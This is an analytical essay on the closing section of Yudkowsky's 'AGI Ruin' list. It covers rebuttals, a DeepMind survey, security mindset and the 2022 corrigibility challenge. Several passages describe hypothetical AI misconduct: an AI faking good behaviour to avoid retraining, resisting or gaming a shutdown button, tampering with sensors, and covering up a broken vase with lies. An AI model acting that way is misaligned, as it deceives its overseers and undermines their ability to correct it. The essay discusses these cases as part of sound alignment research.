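# The claim that the AI alignment field cannot find its own hard problems

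## The closing section of the 2022 list and what it claims

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Most people who worry about it have artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind, though they define AGI differently. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of 51 experts, defines it as AI systems that match or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic say they aim to build such systems. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), another expert survey, uses a stricter definition, requiring AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

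Eliezer Yudkowsky has been warning about AGI since the early 2000s. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose views on alignment are among the most pessimistic, and wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with MIRI's Nate Soares. In June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives 43 numbered reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone. He called it a poorly organized list of rants and said he published it because the alternative was publishing nothing. People are still arguing about it, and the forum copy links to well over a hundred later posts and comments, the most recent from August 2026.

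Yudkowsky sets a modest standard for alignment in the list. He would be satisfied with an AGI that could carry out one enormous engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for a proof of safety or a machine that shares human values exactly. He also does not think the problem is impossible, and writes that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he argues that nobody has that textbook, and that humanity has to succeed on what he calls the first critical try, because if alignment fails the first time anyone runs an AI able to overpower humanity, no one will be left alive to learn from the failure.

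The list has three sections. Items 1 to 9 are strategic and cover why someone has to solve the problem at full difficulty and within a time limit. Items 10 to 36 are technical, and include the worries that good behaviour learned in safe conditions will not carry over to dangerous ones and that nobody can read a neural network well enough to see what it is planning. Items 37 to 43 are about the people working on the problem. In them, Yudkowsky answers an imagined objector who says that a whole field called AI safety exists and is surely making progress.

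### Items 37 to 43

Without the rhetoric, his answer runs as follows.

37. Young scientists and founders start out optimistic and become cynical veterans once reality has corrected them. With AGI the first major failure kills everyone, so nobody gets to become a veteran, and researchers should adopt the veteran's pessimism in advance.
38. The AI safety field is not making real progress, because most people in it choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish. It also lacks a "recognition function", an ability to tell real progress from work that only looks like progress, so a billion dollars would buy mostly noise.
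39. Yudkowsky noticed the lethal difficulties with "the null string as input", meaning that nobody had to argue him into seeing them, and he has little hope of real alignment work from people who waited for an argument. He does not know how to teach this ability, which he connects with security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could fail instead of how it is meant to work.
40. Paying famous geniuses from other fields $5 million each would not produce great alignment work. They made their names where results are quickly and clearly right or wrong, they probably could not tell good alignment work from bad, and neither could the people paying them.
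41. Reading the list does not make anyone a core alignment researcher; the ability to write it from scratch, unprompted, does. Apparently nobody else had written it, although Yudkowsky had left the job undone for about five years, and he concludes that humanity has "only one gamepiece" that can.
42. There is no plan. A world on course to survive would have had a written, public plan decades ago, and every candidate plan in this world has holes that Yudkowsky can point to at once.
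43. The present situation is not what a surviving world looks like. In such a world key people hunt for the flaws in their own plans, the work started earlier, half the people who went into string theory went into alignment instead, and the job of pointing out lethal problems does not fall to "one tired guy with health problems".

Yudkowsky hedges several of these claims. He allows that very talented people in their twenties who have done the reading are a better bet than someone picked at random. He says some of his analysis is guaranteed to be mistaken, though not necessarily in a hopeful direction. He also concedes that somebody else may have understood everything on the list and lacked only the ability to write it up. He ends by saying that many of the better worlds he describes would die anyway.

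### How the claims depend on one another

The seven items contain several different kinds of claims about the field, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

In items 39 and 41, Yudkowsky claims that unprompted generation (noticing an alignment difficulty before anyone has argued for it) is rare and that nobody can do core alignment work without it. He links the two claims by asserting that finding the flaws in his list takes the same ability as writing it. Without that link, rarity proves little. Even if only one person could have compiled the list in 2022, a hundred others might still be able to solve problems on it once somebody had pointed them out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the list item by item in *On AGI Ruin* (2022) and mostly agreed with it, drew a similar distinction in item 41. He accepted that reading the arguments is different from being able to recreate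 them or produce new ones. He called it a "bolder claim" that a person who could not have written something similar cannot usefully do safety research at all.

The claim about incentives in item 38 does not depend on any of this. Even if everyone in the field could write the list, they might still work on publishable problems because those bring in grants and jobs. Researchers with good motives could also work on the hardest problems and lack the talent to make progress. Mowshowitz read into item 38 the further charge that much safety work makes matters worse by speeding up AI. He may be right that Yudkowsky believes this, but Yudkowsky does not argue it there, and the item's claim does not depend on it.

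The incentive claim depends on the claim about judgement, which Yudkowsky makes in items 38 and 40. Researchers are rewarded for appearing to succeed only as long as the people who hand out money and reputation cannot tell apparent success from real success. If the field could reliably recognise real progress, the reward for empty papers should shrink. The claim about judgement does not depend on the incentive claim, since even a field with perfectly good incentives could be unable to tell which of its results matter.

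The claim about money depends most on the others. Yudkowsky expects money to fail because funders cannot identify people with the ability and cannot evaluate what anyone produces. If either reason is wrong, money would buy something. Good judges could find the few able people, and a field with many able people would produce some good work even under bad judges. The items are also in slight tension with each other. In item 40, Yudkowsky has a little more hope for a scheme that separates two kinds of payment than for paying geniuses from other fields. The scheme would credibly promise to pay a lot for good work once it is done, and would separately give advances to people who might do such work later. The promise is worth something only if someone can eventually recognise the good work. That person may be Yudkowsky, who writes that he lacks the stamina to evaluate everything.

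Item 42 makes a factual claim and a speculative one. The factual claim is that nobody has written down a plan for surviving AGI. Readers can check this against the record without assessing the field's talent or motives, although someone has to judge whether a given plan is good enough to count. The speculative claim is that surviving worlds have such plans, and nobody has observed those worlds. Mowshowitz agreed that there was no plan but was not convinced of the rest, because a visible written plan that works, available decades in advance, "is not how humans work".

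In item 43, Yudkowsky bases a gloomy forecast for humanity on his observations about the field in items 38 to 42 and on an assumption about what surviving worlds look like. Someone who rejects the assumption can accept all the observations and remain hopeful. The forecast could also come true if the observations were false, for instance if an able, honest and well-organised field ran out of time.

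In item 37 he reaches pessimism by another route, from the first critical try and a rule of probability. The rule is that a person's present confidence in a hypothesis H should equal the average of the confidence they expect to have after seeing the evidence, with each possible piece of evidence e weighted by its probability:

P(H) = Σ P(e) × P(H | e)

It follows that a person who can foresee growing more pessimistic with experience should be more pessimistic now. The rule is sound, but it does not establish that experience will make a person more pessimistic. For that, Yudkowsky appeals to the many projects that turned out harder than their founders expected, such as the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on AI, whose organisers hoped for a significant advance in a single summer. As Mowshowitz observed, the fact that a failed first attempt would kill everyone does not show how hard the problem is,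 and only removes the usual way of finding out. Item 37 therefore depends on the technical items or the historical pattern, and hardly at all on the six items that follow it.

There has also been some disagreement about how much of MIRI's case rests on the closing section as a whole. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of AI safety work, suggested that the case was almost more about sociology than computer science, since it claims that people will not react in time, coordinate, or give up profits to reduce a risk. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* (2023) that the argument needs only weak assumptions about society, such as that if fifty large AI companies were able to use dangerous AGI, at least one of them would. If Bensinger is right, items 37 to 43 could all be false and AGI could still kill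 everyone, because the problem might defeat even a well-run field. The closing section depends much more on the technical items than they depend on it. Bensinger noted that a reader who thinks alignment is easy will not be moved by any amount of evidence that very few people work on it, so refuting the technical items would remove most of the closing section's force.

### The DeepMind survey

On 12 August 2022 Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, in which eight alignment researchers anonymously rated the whole list. They spoke for themselves and not for DeepMind, whose alignment teams then had some 20 to 25 full-time staff. They marked each item as agree, mostly agree, unclear, mostly disagree or disagree, and some added comments. Krakovna sorted the answers to each item from agreement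 to disagreement, so a column in the results does not correspond to a person. This protected the respondents, but it also means that readers cannot check whether the same people rejected items 39 and 41.

The nine items on which the team reported most agreement all come from the strategic and technical sections. Two of the four items that drew the most disagreement, 39 and 42, belong to the closing section, which the survey labels "civilizational inadequacy" (the thesis that society often fails at important tasks it could do, because nobody able to do them has the incentive). On item 39, most of the team did not think a researcher has to generate all the arguments alone to make progress. On item 42, they did not think a world needs the kind of plan they took Yudkowsky to have in mind. The team was divided on items 38, 41 and 43. Items 37 and 40 appear in none of these groups. The only published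 comment on item 37 came with a rating of "mostly disagree", and the only one on item 40 came with "not sure".

These eight largely shared Yudkowsky's view that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals could easily take over, but they disagreed with what he says about people like themselves. Members of a field might well dispute the charge that it is unproductive even if the charge were true, so their ratings of item 38 should be given less weight.

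The survey has a more serious weakness, which Krakovna and her colleagues acknowledged. Respondents often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much it mattered for the risk from AGI, and many of these answers were recorded as "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree". Krakovna and her colleagues wrote that they should have collected two scores, one for the statement and one for its implications. In the closing section, a respondent could easily agree that there is no plan but think that none is needed, and that view has no obvious place on a single scale.

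Some respondents also worked from one- or two-sentence summaries instead of the original items, although all of them had read the list at some point. The summary of item 38 covers the field's productivity and incentives but omits the claim about the recognition function, so the ratings are a poor guide to what the team thought of that claim. The summary of item 43 is that not enough people have noticed or understood the risks. A respondent could agree with that without having any view about what surviving worlds look like, so the split over item 43 may not be a disagreement about Yudkowsky's inference.

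In a later comment, Krakovna wrote that she expected the overall pattern of agreement to still hold for the team at what was by then Google DeepMind, or perhaps to have shifted somewhat towards disagreement. She had not rerun the survey and said she did not really know. She had hoped other groups would try the survey on themselves. A few people had asked her for the template, but as far as she knew, no group had done so.

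## The argument that a capable researcher finds the difficulties unprompted

In items 39 and 41 of the 2022 list, Yudkowsky reasons from a document to the people who did not write it. He does not set the argument out in steps, but it needs something like these:

1. Because of the first critical try, alignment needs people who notice fatal flaws before reality reveals them.
2. Noticing and fixing the flaws in the list takes the same ability as writing the list unprompted.
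3. Nobody except Yudkowsky wrote it.
4. People with the ability would have written it, or something like it.
5. So almost nobody else has the ability, and almost nobody else can do core alignment work.

Yudkowsky doesn't state the fourth premise, but he partly admits that he needs it when he concedes that someone might know everything on the list and be unable to write.

Unprompted generation is easy to confuse with understanding, extending or solving a difficulty that someone else has raised. Take the worry that an AI might behave well in training only because it has worked out that bad behaviour would get it retrained. A student who can follow and repeat this worry understands it. A researcher who hears it and realises that it also undermines schemes in which one AI checks another has extended it. An engineer who hears it and designs a form of training in which pretending gives the AI no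 advantage has solved it. Unprompted generation comes earlier, when a researcher looks at a promising training scheme and, though nobody has mentioned deception, asks whether an AI that was only pretending to behave well would get the same scores.

Paul Christiano, who was then running the Alignment Research Center, accepted part of the first premise in his reply to the list, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so reality will not force them to solve it in time, and that some of the biggest questions will need careful reasoning more than experiment. But he thought Yudkowsky often went from saying that alignment has to work on the first critical try to saying that nobody can learn about it from experiments and failures before then, and he rejected the second claim. If he is right, weaker systems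 will reveal some of the flaws, and the premise holds only for flaws that stay hidden until AI is dangerous.

In item 13, Yudkowsky guesses, lacking better information, that about half the alignment problems of a superintelligence will first appear after AIs have begun to fake good behaviour. Christiano answered that researchers can study the faking in advance, and that if they solve it, they can then study the later problems. This approach makes foresight less important, but someone still has to think to look for the faking.

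### Security mindset

Yudkowsky links this ability to security mindset, an idea from computer security. Bruce Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, explained it with an ant farm that came without ants. The buyer filled in a card with an address, and the company posted the ants. A friend of Schneier's was surprised that anyone could get ants by post. Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anybody he named. He thought that looking for ways to make things fail does not come naturally to engineers, and suspected that it is much harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking, though he had hopes for a University of Washington course that was trying to teach it.

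Several of Schneier's readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. One of them, Pat Cahalan, answered, rightly it seems, that engineers mostly consider failures that nobody intends, such as a flood or a lightning strike, whereas security people consider failures that an intelligent opponent causes on purpose. In *Security is Mathematics* (2008), Colin Percival raises a more damaging objection, that universities have for centuries trained people to question hidden assumptions. If Percival is right, the mindset is neither special to security nor especially rare.

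Yudkowsky developed the idea in two fictional dialogues that MIRI published in November 2017. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a security professional called Coral explains to a philanthropist called Amber why secure software is so hard to build. Suppose a program takes in one kilobyte at a time, and 10^100 of the roughly 10^2400 possible inputs make it misbehave. A random input has about a one in 10^2300 chance of being bad, so the program could run on random inputs until the end of the universe without trouble, but an adversary who understands it might find a bad input in an afternoon. Coral adds that the search matters more than the adversary, because anything that selects strongly for unusual states will find the ones the designer failed to imagine. Yudkowsky expects a powerful AI to find such gaps in its makers' safety measures.

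Coral sorts people into three levels. "Happy innocents" imagine how their system will work and cannot imagine it failing, even when somebody asks them to. People with "ordinary paranoia" imagine attacks and block them. Amber, at this level, proposes encrypting the file of users' passwords and hiding the key elsewhere on the disk. People with the deeper skill, as Coral describes it, rest the system's safety on a story with as few assumptions as possible. They store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that the computer can check but cannot turn back into the password, so a thief who reads the whole disk still cannot log in.

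Yudkowsky breaks from the fiction to apply this to AGI. Somebody had told him that an AGI was unlikely to grow much more powerful overnight while nobody was watching. He replied that a designer should not have to guess. He said the system should measure its own improvement and, if it improves by more than a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer has checked its progress.

The dialogue also contains an early version of item 39. Coral says that some people ask without prompting how their own cipher might break, while others wait to be asked or demand that someone argue with them. But she is less categorical than Yudkowsky was in 2022. She says that the talent benefits enormously from practice, and wonders whether some people have it but instinctively switch it off for political reasons.

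Yudkowsky had also offered a more ordinary explanation of what people lack. In a written discussion with Rohin Shah in November 2021, he argued that optimists about AGI miss difficulties because they never describe anything concretely. For example, someone proposes an AGI that "just helps humans". When asked how powerful it is, they picture it handing over complete recipes for molecular factories. When asked how safe it is, they picture it giving a mathematician a hint. Yudkowsky argued that no single system is both that powerful and that safe, and that anyone who wrote down one specific case would see this. Describing things concretely sounds like a habit people could learn, which fits badly with his description of the ability in item 39 as opaque machinery he cannot train into others.

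There is little research on whether security mindset is a single ability. Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023), in *The security mindset*, interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified with the term, which they noted has no common definition. They identified three connected activities that develop in different ways: monitoring for anomalies, investigating them to find flaws, and evaluating how much the flaws matter. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how rare the mindset is or whether the interviewees find more flaws than their colleagues. But if the activities do develop separately, someone could be poor at noticing anomalies and excellent at investigating one that a colleague had pointed out, and item 39 makes little allowance for such a person.

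### Why a designer cannot simply hire a critic

Yudkowsky's other dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, explains why he expects a designer who lacks the mindset to fail even after hiring someone who has it. Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million to build drones that buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Its head, Mr Topaz, plans to think about security later. When asked whether somebody might trick the drones into giving money away, he says that of course he won't program them to do that. Amber wants Coral to give him some tips.

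Coral's first objection is that Topaz could not choose a good critic. She borrows an argument from the investor Paul Graham about why large companies cannot hire another Steve Jobs. People with good taste in design can recognise it in others, but most chief executives lack it, so they hire someone who is good at pretending. Coral says the same is true of security, and gives website password rules as evidence. Many sites require a capital letter and a digit, which steers users towards "Password1!" and away from a long random phrase that would be much harder to guess. The rule impresses customers and investors, and apparently nobody at these companies knew enough, or had enough standing, to tell the chief executive it was silly.

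A good critic would also lack authority. An outside adviser has to win an argument every time the secure choice is slower or more expensive, and soon runs out of goodwill. Coral thinks a project of this kind needs full-time security people with real power, including a co-founder. Security also can't be added at the end, because every part that an attacker can reach has to be robust. She estimates that security would add two years or 50% to development time, whichever is less, and calls that optimistic. If the odds against Topaz start at 1,000,000 to 1 and polite advice makes success five times as likely, the odds against it are still 200,000 to 1.

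This explains well why advisers fail, but it does not show that every serious contributor needs the skill. Coral says that security professionals traditionally gather round a new proposal and try to break it, because most bright ideas have flaws, however clever the people who propose them. So even people with the mindset depend on others to find what they missed. She asks ordinary paranoids only to learn the standard deep ideas, have a professional check their reasoning, and then listen. That describes a team in which a few people with authority have the rare skill and the rest do useful work around them. In item 41, Yudkowsky reserves core alignment research for people who could have written the list.

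### Finding problems and solving them

In the second premise, Yudkowsky treats noticing flaws and fixing them as one ability. His case is stronger for noticing, since anyone who can add a missing lethal difficulty to the list is doing what its author did. An exchange under the list was a small test of this. After the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger complained that item 41 was unfair, Yudkowsky invited him to name some difficulties the list had left out. Hubinger gave five off the top of his head, including that nobody can verify that a model is safe without access to its training process, however good their tools for inspecting it.

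The second premise then implies that Hubinger has the ability Yudkowsky thought nobody else had. If Hubinger lacks it because Yudkowsky prompted him, then finding flaws in the list is a different and easier task than writing it, and the premise is false. Yudkowsky instead remarked that he had been trying to list difficulties more central than those. That may be fair, but the argument then depends on who decides what is central.

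Psychologists have studied "problem finding" since the 1960s, and many treat it as separate from problem solving. *The Relation of Scientific Creativity and Evaluation of Scientific Impact* divides scientific thinking into seven processes. The first two are recognising that a problem exists and defining it, but standard tests emphasise the later ones.

Keith Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* describes the best-known experiment, in which Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi asked 31 art students to choose from the same 27 objects, arrange them and draw a still life within an hour. About half quickly settled on an arrangement and spent the rest of the hour drawing it. The others kept handling and rearranging the objects and starting again, some for as long as 50 minutes. Art critics judged the drawings by these explorers more original and more attractive.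 Five years after graduation, the researchers traced 27 of the students and found that the explorers had been far more successful as artists. Eight of the 11 who had explored least had left art altogether. Csikszentmihalyi concluded that the ability to formulate problems "seems to be a faculty of a different order".

Yudkowsky could cite this as some support for his view, since it suggests that skill at execution can't replace finding the right problem. But about half the students did the finding, so it was not rare, at least among art students. And every student had to both find the problem and draw the picture, so the experiment cannot show what happens when one person finds a problem and another solves it.

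Later researchers measured how strongly the abilities go together, with inconsistent results. In *Problem Finding and Creativity*, Abdulla, Paek and colleagues (2018) pooled 40 studies with 6,649 participants and found a correlation of 0.22 between problem finding and creativity, though it varied widely between studies. At that correlation, differences in one account for roughly 5% of the differences in the other.

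In *Which Divergent Thinking Index Is More Associated With Problem Finding Ability?*, Abdulla Alabbasi, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues (2021) gave three tests to 90 sixth-grade pupils. Children who thought of many varied uses for a spoon, a wheel and a toothbrush also tended to list many varied problems in their own lives, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76. The correlations were lower, from 0.14 to 0.31, when the children had to say what an abstract shape might represent. Earlier studies they reviewed had reported correlations from −0.18 to 0.75.

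The tasks in this research, listing problems at school and thinking of uses for a spoon, are very different from finding and fixing a fatal flaw in a training scheme. The research is therefore only weak evidence that finding and fixing flaws are separate abilities, but it gives no support to the claim that they are the same.

The history of science is more helpful, because it includes problems solved by people who did not pose them. Pierre de Fermat posed his Last Theorem in the seventeenth century, and Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. A closer parallel comes from security. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described a kind of cipher in which anyone could know the key for locking a message without being able to unlock it, but they had no complete working example. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found one the following year. They largely divided the work of proposing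 and criticising, with Rivest and Shamir suggesting schemes and Adleman breaking them until one held.

Yudkowsky could point out that Adleman was a full partner, as Coral would recommend, and that the three of them lost an evening when a scheme broke. He could also say that a mathematical conjecture has a clear standard for success, whereas a proposed solution to alignment can look right and still be fatal, so somebody has to notice the flaws in each new solution too. This is a good argument for involving a flaw-finder at every stage, but it doesn't show that everyone who produces a solution has to be one.

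### Whether silence shows inability

Hubinger thought it ridiculously unfair to hold it against other researchers that they had not written Yudkowsky's list. Any author has to choose among a great many thoughts relevant to alignment, and no two would choose the same ones. He also offered a table of earlier sources for the ideas. His point about selection refutes the literal claim, since the absence of this exact list shows nothing about other researchers, but Yudkowsky's argument depends on the absence of any comparable document.

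Christiano also denied that this was missing. He thought the list was mostly rhetoric or teaching, and that other researchers had no reason to prioritize writing one. In his view, the choice of "important" ideas reflected Yudkowsky's intellectual interests more than what matters. He saw the list's main contribution as collecting points that people had already made, while more careful arguments about more important difficulties were appearing elsewhere.

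Christiano gave the example of his own organisation's report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report truthfully what it knows. He counted at least ten difficulties in the report that were of the same type and severity as the roughly 20 technical ones in the list, and about half of them overlapped with those. For example, an AI told to make its sensors show a good outcome can tamper with the sensors, and an AI trained to predict human judgements will learn to copy human mistakes. Christiano was judging his own group's work, but anyone can compare the two documents.

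Some people who answered Hubinger defended Yudkowsky on other grounds, saying that nobody else had explained so clearly and frankly why the world looked doomed. That may well be true, but it may be because other researchers lacked the bluntness or pessimism to write the list, rather than the ability to find technical flaws.

A researcher's failure to list the difficulties is stronger evidence of inability when an able researcher would be more likely to list them. If *p* is the probability that an able researcher would write such a list, learning that a particular researcher hasn't written one multiplies the odds that the researcher lacks the ability by 1/(1 − *p*). That factor is 10 when *p* is 0.9, but only about 1.1 when *p* is 0.1.

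Yudkowsky's argument is stronger when it rests on the silence of the whole field. If there were 100 able people and each had an independent 10% chance of writing a list of the difficulties, the chance that none would is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. With five able people it is 59%. So even if most able people would have written nothing, the absence of any list is evidence against there being many such people. But the calculation assumes that they kept quiet for unrelated reasons, and they had an obvious reason in common. Everyone in the field knew that Yudkowsky was the person who wrote this kind of thing, and many of them were writing for readers who had already heard it from him.

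Yudkowsky's record shows how low *p* can be. He was able to write the list and believed its subject was the most important in the world, but still put it off for years. He says in its preamble that he had tried several times to write a well-organised version and failed. A direct test would be better evidence than silence, and later that month he set one by challenging others to write about corrigibility, meaning that an AI does not resist correction or shutdown by its operators.

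### The null string

Yudkowsky's claim to have worked all this out from "the null string" also met objections. One commenter thought it did not fit his essays about his own early thinking. He had started out wanting to build AGI and had seen the difficulties only later.

Yudkowsky partly conceded the point. He wrote that the input had been a "nearly empty string of uncommon social inputs", plus all sorts of facts about the world, including things other people had observed. He named five people who had in effect told him the subject was important: the roboticist Hans Moravec, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the science writer Ed Regis, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, and the transhumanist philosopher Max More. But he said none of them had argued him out of anything.

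The distinction is reasonable. Vinge could persuade a teenage Yudkowsky that superhuman AI was coming without explaining why a training method would fail, and working out the failure would still be an achievement. But other researchers then deserve the same allowance. Someone who learned from Yudkowsky that AGI might be dangerous, and then found a new way for training to go wrong, had much the same kind of input as Yudkowsky had from Vinge.

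*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper Hubinger co-wrote, describes how an AI might develop goals of its own during training. One commenter who defended Yudkowsky praised the paper but remembered it as prompted work, and imagined that Yudkowsky saw it as a publishable version of an idea he already had. Nearly everyone in alignment has read Yudkowsky or talked to people who have, so hardly anyone who came to the field later could pass by that standard, and the test would measure who arrived first.

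The result of this test would also depend on when somebody applied it. Yudkowsky would have failed it in the years when he simply wanted to build AGI, and a researcher who has not noticed the difficulties so far may be no further behind than he was then.

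## Attempts to test and teach the skill

The person who wrote the top-rated comment under the 2022 list thought that many other people could have written a similar list. Readers asked Yudkowsky why he had never challenged anybody to try. He answered that such tests do no good and persuade nobody. He also said he doesn't really believe in them, since he would fail many tests that other people designed around what they found easy. But because people had asked, he posted *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* in June 2022 and said he might be pleasantly surprised.

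Yudkowsky was co-writing an online novel about a visitor from dath ilan, an imaginary world that handles AI far more carefully than ours. His next "tag", or turn in the story, would set out the principles that dath ilan's researchers had worked out for corrigible AGI. He had expected to write about 1,500 words but wrote 2,169 in one afternoon. Readers had a day or so to write something better before he published his tag.

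### Corrigibility

An AI's makers want it to accept correction and shutdown because they will probably get something wrong the first time. This property, called corrigibility, is hard to achieve because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist. For example, an AI whose goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch it once someone has switched it off.

In 2015 Yudkowsky, Soares and two colleagues studied a simplified version of the problem, in which an AI has a shutdown button. Suppose the AI gets 10 points for finishing its task. If it gets 5 points for shutting down when someone presses the button, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If it gets 15, it gains by tricking someone into pressing the button. If it gets exactly 10, it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to keep the button working or to put one in any other AI it builds. They knew of no rule that avoided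 all these problems. They also wanted a corrigible AI not to deceive its operators, and to repair broken safeguards or at least report them.

In the less formal 2022 challenge, Yudkowsky asked for principles that designers could build into an AI meant to do one limited job without destroying the world. A reader later copied Yudkowsky's own answer to a forum as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. One of its principles is low impact, which means looking for a solution that changes little else. Yudkowsky gives the example of an animated broom told to fill a cauldron. Most ways of filling the cauldron leave the workshop dry, so a low-impact broom has a reason not to flood the workshop. Another principle is myopia, which means splitting a job into short stages and giving each one to a separate copy of the AI that does not look beyond its own stage.

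He also explains how low impact could go wrong. An AI told to minimize its impact might try to freeze the universe. It might also cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient died, because a survivor would go on to change things.

### The entries

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, wrote a list of fifteen points in about 40 minutes. He suggested keeping the AI unsure about its exact task, so that it asks people what they want, and penalising it slightly for every step of reasoning. He also proposed tripwires, which are heavy penalties for disturbing certain things unrelated to its task, without telling the AI which things. The first person to reply called it the best list so far and "what to beat".

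In a second reply, a critic objected to Kulveit's third point, which was to give the AI the ultimate goal of ceasing to exist and make finishing the task the simplest way to achieve it. The critic said a powerful AI might just blow itself up, or destroy everything else so that nobody could ever rebuild it.

Kulveit thought that a capable writer with help from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, could make the list ten times longer in a few hours or days, but he saw no sense in doing it himself. He readily agreed that nobody wrote better fiction about alignment than Yudkowsky, but he took the disputed claim to be that nobody else could invent the principles. In August 2023 another writer expanded his list into a full post in about three hours.

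John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, spent one and a half to three hours on a longer entry. He reasoned that corrigibility is for failing safely and perhaps getting a second try, so the AI should stop at the first sign of trouble and explain loudly what went wrong. But he warned that designers who keep changing a system until the errors stop may select one that hides its failures.

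Most of Wentworth's other points concern locality and understandability. Locality means that the AI should not affect, think about or optimise anything outside a small region of space and time, and that this region should not include its users or its own hardware. He noticed that these rules conflict, since an AI has to think about the outside world to avoid accidentally affecting it. He proposed choosing jobs where the conflict doesn't arise and having the AI report an error where it does. Understandability means that the AI should reason in concepts that people share, and that its plans should be no more complicated than the job needs. He admitted that a system built this way would probably do nothing useful at first. He also doubted that Yudkowsky's use of "corrigibility" referred to a single coherent concept.

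The other entries varied a lot. One person assumed that everybody else would describe the inside of the AI, so they described its surroundings instead, including special hardware, three processors that have to agree, and automatic power cuts whenever anything looks odd. Another had drunk a pint and wrote for an hour with the help of OpenAI's text generator. A third, who claimed to be a total amateur, offered an hour's thoughts as a baseline and advised anyone whose list wasn't significantly better to pause before working on AI.

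### Christiano's vase

Christiano found the challenge useful for prompting thought, but he declined to write a list. He didn't know what anyone would do with a long list of items like "shuts down when asked", and wanted to discuss how an AI's training or operation could make it corrigible. He also predicted that the outcome would depend mainly on taste.

Instead, he imagined an AI that accidentally breaks a valuable vase while cleaning someone's house. It could tell the owner, or it could sweep up the pieces and say nothing. It could try a weak cover-up, putting another object in the vase's place and denying all knowledge if asked. Or it could buy a similar vase and invent an elaborate set of lies. The owner would rate honesty highly, silence lower and the weak cover-up lower still. The elaborate cover-up would get the best rating, because the owner would never notice anything wrong.

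The behaviour that earns high ratings therefore falls into two groups, one honest and one successfully deceptive, with badly rated half-measures in between. Christiano called this kind of distinction "crisp", because it doesn't depend on where the line is drawn. The same split appears when an operator tells an AI to turn itself off. The operator will rate feeble resistance badly, but can't give a bad rating to an AI that has overpowered them. If Christiano is right, corrigibility is a natural category that an AI could learn fairly quickly, and a list of principles describes its symptoms.

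Other commenters were not sure the gap is real. The gap is easy to see among four options in a row, but a real AI has vastly more plans to choose from, and some might lead from honesty to deception in small steps. Christiano agreed that nobody can define the space of possible behaviours so that the two groups are separate, and said the problem would probably be solved if anyone could. He also did not think the obvious ways of using the gap to keep an AI honest would work reliably. An owner might also prefer not to hear about broken vases, which makes a considerate replacement look much like a deceptive one. Christiano thought this would not change which behaviours belong in which group, but he did not show why.

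His comment would have scored close to zero as an answer to the challenge, but it became the highest-rated one in the thread, and a reader wrote that it gave a better sense of why corrigibility might be natural than anything else they had read.

### Yudkowsky's list beside the others

Yudkowsky's published list has sixteen principles, and he advises against building the last in a hurry. It describes an AI that understands corrigibility in general, well enough to supply principles its makers forgot. Max Harms instead puts deference at the centre of the design, and argued in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin that the only safe AGI is one that defers entirely to its operators and has no views about how the world should be.

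Some of the principles that Yudkowsky and his readers wrote were nearly the same. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to think in concepts that have short descriptions in its operators' language, so that they can inspect its reasoning directly. Wentworth wanted the same thing, a "human-legible ontology", for much the same reason.

The match is stranger on the principle Yudkowsky calls behaviorism, which is that the AI should not model other minds in accurate detail. One of his reasons is that the AI might come to suspect that it is in a box built by hostile aliens, who will punish it unless it manipulates its operators. Lauro Langosco, who wrote his entry before reading any of the others, also wanted an AI that doesn't simulate other minds more than its job requires and doesn't come to believe that manipulative aliens are simulating it. Two people are unlikely to think of those aliens independently,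 but alignment researchers had been discussing them for years, and Langosco said that most of his points were obviously unoriginal.

Nobody who answered the challenge seems to have proposed Yudkowsky's principle that an AI built in a hurry should not contain an exact description of what people value, even if someone had one. His reason was that changing a plus to a minus somewhere in such an AI could make it pursue the worst possible outcome instead of the best. Langosco also didn't want the AI to infer and pursue its users' goals, but he did not give this reason. Yudkowsky has no principle about preferring actions that can be undone, while one of his readers built a whole entry around that idea.

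The challenge already contained four of the ideas in Yudkowsky's list, at least in outline: low impact, shutdownability, myopia and quantilization, which means choosing at random among good options instead of taking the best. By a rough count, seven of the other eleven principles have a fairly close counterpart in the entries. This comparison is generous to the entrants, since it sets one author against all of them combined. But most of them spent an hour or two, and Yudkowsky had been writing about the subject for years.

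One commenter hoped that Yudkowsky and Christiano would grade the entries. Nobody posted grades in the thread or announced whether any entry had beaten Yudkowsky's.

### What the challenge could measure

The challenge could not have tested whether people come up with principles unprompted, because it gave readers a topic and four examples. At most, it could show whether people produce good principles when asked, and several did.

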